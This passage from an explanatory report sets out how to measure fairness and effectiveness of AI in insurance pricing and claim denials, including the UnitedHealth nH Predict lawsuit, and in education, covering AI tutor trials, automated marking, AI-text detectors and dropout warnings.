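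One solution is to estimate, without building another model, whether a better one could exist. For a given model size and amount of training data, each gap in average scores between two groups has a lowest achievable error. Plotting that error against the gap gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can't reduce its gap without making more errors, but a model far from it could have been fairer without losing accuracy.

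The claimant trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty for unequal scores, and plots each model's error against its score gap to trace a frontier. The claimant repeats this with other model and dataset sizes, fits a formula for how the frontier moves as both grow, and extends it to the size of the disputed model. As few as seven small models may be enough. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the disputed model and its training set. The defendant would have to supply everything except the test data.

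The formula gives an upper limit on the frontier's error. If the disputed model makes more errors than the limit allows at its gap, a better model should exist, but if it makes fewer, the test is inconclusive. The formula assumes that the protected trait affects the outcome in one simple way. Simulations suggest that the method tolerates some departures from its assumptions, but Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. If the data record whom past recruiters chose, the method treats those choices as correct.

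Courts haven't yet said whether they would accept such an estimate as proof. Cen and colleagues suggest that even if courts don't accept it, a claimant could use it to support a new request for the model or data after a judge has refused the first one.

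## Insurance: testing for unfair prices and refusals

Insurance prices are easier to check than hiring scores, at least for anyone with access to the insurer's records, which show what its customers' claims cost. Outsiders who request test quotes can't see those costs.

Insurers use AI at most points where they deal with a customer, including price quotes, underwriting (deciding whom to cover and on what terms), claims, fraud detection and prior authorisation, in which a health insurer decides whether to pay for treatment before the patient receives it. A draft questionnaire in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) lists these uses. The document comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate.

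A pricing model's mistakes show up in the claims records, but the selective labels problem hides some mistakes in refusals and fraud detection. An insurer has no claims records for applicants it refused, and if it investigates only the claims its fraud software flags, it can't count the fraud the software misses.

### Expected cost and the proxy objection

Some customers cost more to insure than others, so a price gap between two groups doesn't by itself show unfair treatment. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, consider a price fair if it is in line with the customer's expected cost, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. A driver with a 5% annual chance of an $8,000 claim costs an insurer $400 a year on average, plus expenses. On this view, unfair discrimination means charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. Defenders of this view add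 that an insurer that overcharges careful drivers will lose them to rivals and then have to raise prices for the drivers who stay.

An insurer can check this standard with the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. If the ratio is 80% for one group and 70% for another, the second group gets less back in claims for the premiums it pays. The British regulator used similar reasoning when it accounted for expected claims in its analysis of car insurance.

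Critics object that an input may predict cost only because it is a proxy for race, which insurers generally may not use. Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers. Those in group A cost it $400 a year, and those in group B cost it $600 because they live near more dangerous roads, which the insurer hasn't measured. Four-fifths of group A have good credit scores and four-fifths of group B have poor ones, but within each group credit scores don't predict claims. The insurer sees that customers with good scores cost $440 on average and those with poor scores $560, and charges accordingly.

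Now suppose credit scores do predict claims, so that drivers with good scores cost the insurer $400 and those with poor scores cost $600, whichever group they belong to.

| | Score is only a proxy | Score itself predicts cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, group A | $464 | $440 |
| Average price, group B | $536 | $560 |
| Gap | $72 | $120 |

The larger gap is easier to defend than the smaller one, which actuaries and critics dispute. An actuary can point out that group B costs $600 and pays only $536. A critic can answer that the score contains no information about anyone's driving, and that without it everybody would pay $500. More claims data won't settle this, since both sides accept the figures. Measuring the roads directly would base prices on the real hazard, but group B would then pay even more. Some critics would object to that too if past discrimination had influenced who lives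 near those roads.

Colorado put parts of both views into a law on insurers' use of outside data about consumers. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a trait such as race, their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a group with that trait, and that outcome exceeds what the data's reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs justifies. An insurer can therefore defend a gap between groups by pointing to costs, but someone has to measure how much of the gap those costs justify.

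### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Insurers rarely know their customers' race, so they have to estimate it before they can compare groups. The usual method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and then adjusts that share for where the customer lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each group, the analyst multiplies the two numbers on the right, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

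Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and that members of group 2 are three times as likely as members of group 1 to live in the customer's area. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group 2. Dividing each by the total of 1.8 gives probabilities of one third and two thirds. Group 1 was more likely based on the surname alone, but group 2 is more likely once the address is included. A version from the research organisation RAND, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), also uses first names.

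The formula assumes that within a group, surname and area are unrelated. This is doubtful for a broad category such as "Asian", because people with Vietnamese surnames and people with Indian surnames often live in different places. The formula also assumes that the insurer's customers resemble the general population used to build the name and address tables. Taking a spouse's surname also causes errors.

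Errors in estimated group membership can make a price gap look smaller or larger than it is. If one group pays $500 on average and the other $600, but a random fifth of the people under each label belong to the other group, the measured averages are $520 and $580, a gap of $60 instead of $100.

The measured price gap between racial groups can be too large when address determines both the price and the estimate of race. Suppose an insurer charges everyone $600 in the north of a city and $500 in the south. Two groups are equally large, but 60% of group 2 live in the north, compared with 40% of group 1. Group 2 pays $560 on average and group 1 pays $540, a gap of $20. If surnames give no information about race and the analyst labels everyone in the north as group 2 and everyone in the south as group 1, the measured gap is $100.

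The analyst can avoid that error by using the probabilities as weights, counting each northerner as 60% of a member of group 2 and 40% of a member of group 1. This gives the correct $20, but only because neighbours pay the same price. If credit scores made members of group 2 pay more than their neighbours in group 1, the weighted average would leave out that part of the gap.

### Colorado's test, which no insurer has to run

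In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule that would have required life insurers to use BIFSG if they used outside consumer data such as credit scores, shopping habits or court records. *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* sets out the test in five steps.

1. Estimate the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since the insurer began using such data, in four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White.
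2. Compare approval rates with those of White applicants. The insurer may use a regression, a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors, to allow for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level and is at least five percentage points, the insurer goes on to step 4.
3. Compare prices per $1,000 of cover in the same way. The insurer goes on to step 4 if the gap is significant and the group's price is at least 5% above the average for all policies.
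4. Look for the input responsible. The insurer models its approvals or prices from all its inputs, then repeats the exercise with estimated race added. If the weight on any piece of outside data changes, the rule deems that input unfairly discriminatory.
5. Correct the problem, test the correction, and report the results to the regulator every year.

The draft is unusually specific, so its weaknesses are easy to see. In step 3, the average for all policies includes the group being tested, which understates the price gap between groups. Suppose White customers pay $10 per $1,000 of cover and Hispanic customers, who hold a fifth of the policies, pay $10.60. The overall average is then $10.12. Hispanic customers pay 6% more than White customers but only 4.7% more than the average, so the insurer passes. The draft also enters race into the models as separate categories and sets no minimum probability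 for assigning someone to a category, so it allows the labelling errors described above.

Step 4 has a more serious flaw because it models prices instead of claims. In the credit-score example, the insurer's price depends on the score alone, so adding race to a model of the price changes nothing, and a score that is purely a proxy for race passes the test. A model of claims would catch the proxy, because adding race would reduce the extra cost linked to a poor score from $120 to zero. In the market where scores really predict claims, the extra cost would stay at $200. Modelling claims would be harder for life insurers than for car insurers, because most life insurance customers won't die for decades. Step 4 also sets no minimum size for a change in weight to count, and with real data the weights nearly always change slightly.

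Colorado has adopted a governance rule but not the test. The rule took effect for life insurers in November 2023 and for car and health insurers in October 2025. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have board oversight, keep an up-to-date inventory of their models and outside data, and monitor for drift. Insurers also remain responsible for what their vendors supply. For car insurers, outside data include telematics, such as records of a driver's speed and location. When a model informs a health insurer's decision to refuse or change requested treatment, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for it.

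According to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), an earlier version of the regulation would have required insurers to document an evaluation of their data for bias and give customers a clear explanation of an adverse decision, but the regulator dropped these requirements. The law firm also warns that BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate into any test.

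The final rule requires insurers to correct any unfair racial discrimination they detect through the regulator's quantitative tests, but the regulator has set no such tests. It has therefore excused insurers from describing these tests in their annual reports. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited this waiver to life insurers' reports for 2024 and 2025 and said later reports would have to include test results. The regulator reissued the bulletin in June 2026, and the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the regulator adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

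### Questionnaires and guidance elsewhere

The NAIC's project is broader than Colorado's but less exact. Originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, it is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Its four parts cover how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how the insurer governs them, its high-risk models, and the data they use. Twelve states, including Colorado, began testing it in March 2026. Some added it to examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to companies as a separate questionnaire. In August the NAIC planned two rounds of public comment and a vote on the final version at its autumn meeting.

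The draft published in August includes questions about what testing insurers do and whether the testers are independent of the developers, but it doesn't prescribe a test or set a pass mark. Regulators can choose whether to use it, as Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, explained in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). They may also let an insurer use its own threshold for which systems are important enough to report, and they keep the answers confidential.

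The questionnaire could still give regulators evidence they now lack. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that the answer he hears most consistently to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He said he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested asking for an example of a person challenging a system's result and changing it.

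EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, addressed its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) to national supervisors. It expects stricter controls on systems that carry more risk. The opinion excludes uses that the EU AI Act bans or classes as high-risk. Those high-risk uses include pricing in life and health insurance, so the opinion matters most for products such as car and home insurance. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) notes that the opinion interprets existing law and introduces no new rules.

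Neither the NAIC's draft nor the European opinion requires insurers to publish tests of their prices, and Colorado treats the reports it receives as confidential. Most published results therefore come from matched tests of quotes and from the British regulator's study.

### Why successful appeals don't measure wrong refusals

When a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient can appeal. The share of appeals that succeed is not the share of refusals that were wrong, though people often quote it that way. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and 90 of those appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,900 denials. The insurer could have been wrong in anywhere from 90 of the 10,000 cases (0.9%), if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 9,990 (99.9%), if all of them were wrong.

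Real figures leave the share of wrong denials almost as uncertain. About half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, these insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. By the same calculation, between 9% and 98% of the denials could have been wrong.

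Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that every successful appeal exposed a mistake. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have followed the rules. Appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical, since patients with strong evidence and a persistent doctor have more reason to appeal. An insurer that made appealing easier would probably receive weaker appeals, and its overturn rate would fall even if the quality of its refusals had not changed.

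Overturn rates are no better for comparing types of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that in 2025, 67% of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage and 43% in the plans that individuals buy on the government's marketplaces. But the marketplace insurers denied 18% of requests, compared with 12% in Medicare Advantage, so either group could be making more mistakes.

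Denial rates have the same limitation. A June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department examined 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, using data from June 2024. They refused 12% of requests for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after hospital, and the rates of individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences between patients are unlikely to explain the whole range, so the same patient's chance of a refusal probably depends on the insurer. But the range doesn't show whether the strict insurers refuse necessary care or the lenient ones pay for unnecessary stays. Either mistake would be expensive, because the average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization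 Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

### Reviewing a random sample of refusals

An insurer or regulator can estimate how often refusals are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. Clinicians who don't work for the insurer read each patient's file as it stood on the day of the decision and apply the same coverage rules, without knowing whether the patient appealed. A second clinician independently reviews some of the files to show how often the reviewers disagree.

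If the reviewers find *w* wrong refusals in a sample of *n*, the estimated error rate is *p* = *w* ÷ *n*, and the 95% interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

Suppose they review 400 of the 10,000 denials and find that 80 were wrong. The estimated share of wrong denials is then 20%, with an interval from about 16% to 24%. Reviewing 400 files is enough to narrow the range left by the appeals, 0.9% to 99.9%, to about eight percentage points.

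The inspector general's office did this in an earlier report, from 2022. It reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That was well below the overturn rates on appeal, but if the same rate held across millions of denials, hundreds of thousands of patients a year would be refused care that met the rules. The review did not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

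To learn whether an AI tool causes wrong refusals, the insurer would have to randomly assign incoming requests to staff who see the tool's output and staff who don't, then have reviewers check a sample of decisions from both groups. The sample should include approvals, because a tool could reduce wrong refusals by approving everything, and the insurer would then pay for unnecessary treatment.

A current US government trial could provide such evidence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that in January 2026 the government began using what it calls "enhanced technology" for prior authorisation of certain services in traditional Medicare in six states. Comparing those states with others could show whether spending falls, but somebody would still have to review a sample of the refusals to find out how many are wrong.

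### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has established

The best-known case about AI-assisted refusals is a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, which patients' families and other plaintiffs filed in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the allegation that the companies used the program to deny care in violation of the plaintiffs' insurance agreements.

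The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also estimates that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

The court has not ruled on whether the program's estimates were accurate or whether they replaced doctors' judgement. The two sides' *Joint Status Report* (2025) records that they had agreed on no facts as of September 2025. It also records that claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith had survived the companies' attempt to have the case dismissed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) states that UnitedHealth had asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering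 to whether it used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors".

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still arguing over pretrial matters in August.

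A judgment may not settle whether the program works. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on a promise in the plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth could lose because software made those decisions, even if the software was usually right. It could also win by showing that a doctor made every decision, even if the doctors nearly always followed a poor estimate. The documents could be more informative than the verdict if they include the program's estimates and the patients' records, because independent clinicians could then review a random sample of the refusals.

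## Education: trials of learning and tests of marking, cheating detection and dropout warnings

The effects of AI are easier to measure in education than in insurance, because schools keep testing their pupils, while insurers seldom learn what happened to a patient after a refusal. Pupils with and without an AI tutor sit the same exams, so researchers can compare the two groups with few missing results. Several teams have run large randomised trials of AI tutors. There is less evidence on systems that mark essays, flag work as AI-written or predict which pupils will drop out.

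### How a school trial works

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI ran a trial in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. They tested Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers.

1. Publish the plan. The protocol, Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*, went into a public registry. Registration makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.
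2. Choose what to randomise. Assigning pupils one by one gives the most precise answer, but classmates share a teacher and talk to each other. The researchers therefore assigned whole classes. Within each school and grade, about half of the maths classes used Gemini and the rest had their usual lessons, 48 classes in all.
3. Test everyone at the start, and treat both groups alike in other respects. All the teachers had the same training before they learned which classes would get Gemini.
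4. Record actual use. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons, or 12 hours over eight weeks, and 69% of pupils reached 12 hours.
5. Test everyone again without the AI. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.
6. Compare all the pupils as assigned, including those who hardly used the tool. Dropping the light users would leave the keenest pupils in one group and everybody in the other.

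Different trials use different tests, so researchers divide the gap in average scores by the standard deviation:

effect = (average score with AI − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of scores

In Sierra Leone the effect was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. The interval is wide because pupils in the same class tend to get similar results. Although 1,763 pupils took part, the result is about as precise as one from a trial of 300 pupils assigned individually.

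Press releases often convert such effects into months or years of learning, but the conversions aren't comparable. Google's team equates the gain of 0.26 in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, because pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically gain little in a school year. Accelerate, an American research organisation, equates 0.11 with three months. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months.

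The effect of 0.38 that *Teaching with Gemini* reports for pupils who completed 12 hours with the tool is also less certain than it looks. It is roughly the overall effect divided by the share of pupils who got that far (69%), which assumes that a pupil with 11 hours gained nothing. The same team also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, which comes to only 0.19 for 12 hours.

Stronger pupils gained more. On the reported figures, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. The tool might therefore not help a school's weakest pupils catch up.

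In the trial, pupils used the chatbot in pairs on tablets or computers. Teachers wrote starter prompts and led a discussion afterwards, and a field monitor in each school charged the devices and fixed faults. Some of the gain may have come from the pair work or the better-prepared lessons rather than the chatbot. The app also switched to a newer Gemini model for the last three weeks, so the result covers two versions of the model.

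### Small gains and little conversation in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial of an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

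Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The first-year estimate was 0.02, which chance could easily explain, and the second-year estimate was 0.08.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, emphasises 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. By the second year, about 39% of pupils in the treated group had left the remedial sessions, many because their scores had improved. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the main comparison, which gave a second-year effect of 0.08, because dropping them would have removed the pupils whom the programme had helped most. They then divided 0.08 by the 61% who remained to get 0.14, which is too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit. For a district deciding whether to buy the programme, 0.08 is the better planning figure,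 because pupils will leave its sessions too.

The trial couldn't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the practice exercises, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared the gain per hour of practice with the gain in an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI. They found a gain of 0.007 standard deviations per hour. The earlier study had found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their time best, so the practice alone could account for the whole gain.

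Records of pupils' messages suggest why. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more than before.

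Low use is an old problem in educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one pupil in 20 uses a product as its maker recommends. A vendor that reports results only for those pupils is mostly describing unusually motivated children.

A cleaner test would give everybody the same exercises and randomise only the AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) used that design with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same county.

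### Lower grades at a university where few students used the tutor

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

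Yet only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that a tool so few students used can't plausibly have lowered grades that much. Arithmetic supports this objection. If the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take a median student to about the 3rd percentile.

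The assistant's arrival could have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors taught differently or students felt freer to use other chatbots. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Final grades aren't a common test because they can depend on how each instructor sets and marks the work, and participation depends partly on how many online activities an instructor sets. An exam shared by all sections and marked by outsiders would have helped separate these explanations.

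The trial is weak evidence about AI tutoring because the assistant answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

### Why the results differ

A month after the Maryland results came out, a larger university trial suggested the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors in statistics, finance and other applied subjects to design their own AI tools. Some instructors, chosen at random, introduced the tools at once, and the others did so a term later. The researchers then compared how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier years.

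| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned by lot | 48 classes | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors | 55 classes |
| Place of the AI | Half of maths lessons, led by the teacher | Optional help during required practice | Optional study aid | Chosen by each instructor |
| Alternative | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with software | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Same kinds of course, AI a term later |
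| Outcome | Outside firm's maths test | District's maths test | Final course grades | Exams without AI |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course | +0.32 |

These results are compatible because each trial compared a different package with a different alternative. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, pupils used the chatbot in class because their teachers had built lessons around it. In Tennessee, pupils could ignore the tutor and often did, and many in the comparison group also had software that adjusted to their level. In Maryland, most students never tried the tool.

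Li and colleagues credit their result to letting instructors design the AI. That is plausible but untested, because the trial had no group of classes with an off-the-shelf tool. Maryland's instructors could also choose the course materials and switch modes, but few changed the default. The researchers excluded classes whose teacher, syllabus or exams changed during the study, and for exam results they also excluded classes that allowed AI in the exam. They announced the rule on changed classes in advance, but exclusions after a lottery can still make the groups less alike. The interval for the effect is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

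Some trials compare AI with a human tutor instead of with ordinary lessons, which is a harder test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of supervised AI tutoring by Google and the maths platform Eedi, with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after AI-drafted help, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors. An expert tutor checked every AI message before sending it, so the result doesn't cover unsupervised AI tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal gains from unsupervised AI tutoring and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school.

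### Good practice scores can hide weaker learning

A pupil with a chatbot can finish an exercise without learning how to do it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths practice. These pupils solved more practice problems than the comparison group but scored 17% lower in an exam without the AI. Nearly all of this harm disappeared among pupils who used a version that gave guidance like a tutor. If the researchers had measured only the practice problems, the unrestricted chatbot would have appeared to help pupils learn.

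Oreopoulos and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in an experiment that lasted one class session and included more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

A chatbot that gives answers does not always harm learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomised 334 university students who were preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read the text on their own first. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain of 0.25 standard deviations among undergraduates learning a new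 topic, which persisted a week later. Students who want to understand something may use a chatbot differently from pupils who want to finish an exercise. Neither experiment shows how a year of relying on a chatbot affects learning.

The same caution applies to tools for teachers, which can save time and still leave some pupils worse off. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for independent trials in English schools, funded a trial of ChatGPT with 259 science teachers. It reported in 2024 that using ChatGPT cut their lesson planning time by 31%, but the trial didn't measure what pupils learned. In a later trial of an AI assistant for teachers, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, pupils felt less motivated, and those whose teachers were weaker at the start scored lower in their final exams.

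### Marking: agreement with human markers

To test marking software, an evaluator gives it answers that people have already marked and compares the two sets of marks. The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. It treats a near miss and a gross error alike, so test makers usually add a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the marks) ÷ (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

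A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. Squaring the errors makes an error of three marks count nine times as much as an error of one.

Marking software can agree closely with human markers overall and still be biased against one group. Suppose it marks 1,000 essays, 100 of them by pupils whose first language isn't English, and is never more than one mark away from the human marker. It could still have given every one of those 100 essays one mark less than the human did.

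| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the human | 756 | 84 | 840 |
| Software one mark higher | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Software one mark lower | 72 | 16 | 88 |
| Share with the same mark | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Average difference in marks | 0 | −0.16 | −0.016 |

The software's marks match the human's equally often in both groups. If marks in each group have a standard deviation of one, kappa is also about 0.92 in both. But the software's errors for first-language writers cancel out, while every error for a second-language writer lowers their score by one mark. An evaluator would see this only by calculating the average difference for each group, keeping the plus or minus sign.

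Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), researchers at the American testing company ETS, included that check in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They recommended a kappa of at least 0.70 and an average software score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average overall and within 0.10 for every group. The software in the table meets the first two criteria but not the third.

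Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) found such gaps when they compared human marks with those of ETS's e-rater software on two large admissions tests, the TOEFL and the GRE. The marks were very similar for most groups, with some notable exceptions. For example, the software tended to give essays from mainland China higher marks than human markers did.

All these checks treat the human mark as correct, so software that copies markers' bias against a dialect will pass them, much as a hiring program can copy supervisors' bias. An evaluator can detect part of this bias with a matched-pair test, rewriting an answer in the grammar typical of another group while keeping the content the same. The mark shouldn't change in a science test, but an English test may be meant to assess grammar, so the examiners first have to decide which differences should count.

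Essays collected before the software came into use also can't show how pupils will write for it. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that strings impressive words into meaningless essays, and automated markers gave some of them high scores. Large language models can also give the same essay different marks on different days. A test should therefore have the software mark the same essays more than once and include deliberate attempts to fool it.

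### Cheating detectors and second-language writers

In the tests on admissions essays and academic texts, false positive rates for AI-text detection ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. Those tests don't show how often a detector wrongly flags work by students who write in a second language.

The best-known finding on that question comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but hardly any of a set of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged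 far fewer of them.

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) later built their own detectors from a large sample of GRE essays and found no such bias against non-native speakers. The detectors identified AI-written essays almost perfectly. The two studies are compatible, because the earlier one tested early public products on writing they may not have been designed for, while the newer one tested detectors on the kind of essay they were trained on. The 61% figure is out of date for today's products, but the 2024 result doesn't show that today's products are unbiased, because schools don't buy the detectors it tested.

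A university can check a product as Isley and colleagues did, on its own students' writing from before ChatGPT. If the product flags none of *n* such essays, its actual false positive rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate for second-language writers is under 1%, the university needs about 300 of their old essays without a single flag. With 91 essays and no flags, it could show only that the rate is below about 3%.

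The university can't use old essays to measure how many AI-written texts a detector misses. It could instead ask volunteers to write some essays alone and others with a chatbot, disguising the AI's part as a cheating student would. The test should also include honest essays that students have run through grammar software, which were rarer in 2022 and which university rules treat differently.

### Dropout warnings: accurate predictions, uncertain help

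Wisconsin's dropout warning system sorted pupils well by risk, but Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether its labels raised graduation rates. High-risk pupils in Wisconsin are concentrated in particular schools and districts, so the researchers argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by targeting those places, without scoring individual pupils. This would also avoid labelling pupils. The argument depends on inequality between schools, so it may not hold where each school has a similar mix of pupils.

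The evidence is somewhat better for simpler warnings that come with a plan of action. In *Getting Students on Track for Graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomised 73 high schools in the American Midwest. About half adopted a system that flags pupils for poor attendance, failed courses and similar signs, with a team of staff trained to respond. After a year, 10% of pupils in these schools were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. The study didn't last long enough to measure graduation, and it couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the staff teams, who might have helped as many pupils using their own judgement.

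A stronger trial would measure the value of the score itself. Schools would have the same staff and budget for extra help, and a lottery would decide whether counsellors saw the predictions. If 70% of high-risk pupils normally graduate on time, detecting a rise to 75% would take about 1,250 such pupils in each group, and more if the lottery assigned whole schools. The graduation results would take years, because the warnings come in middle school. In the meantime, schools could track whether counsellors contacted the flagged pupils and whether attendance improved.

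### Who tests school products before purchase

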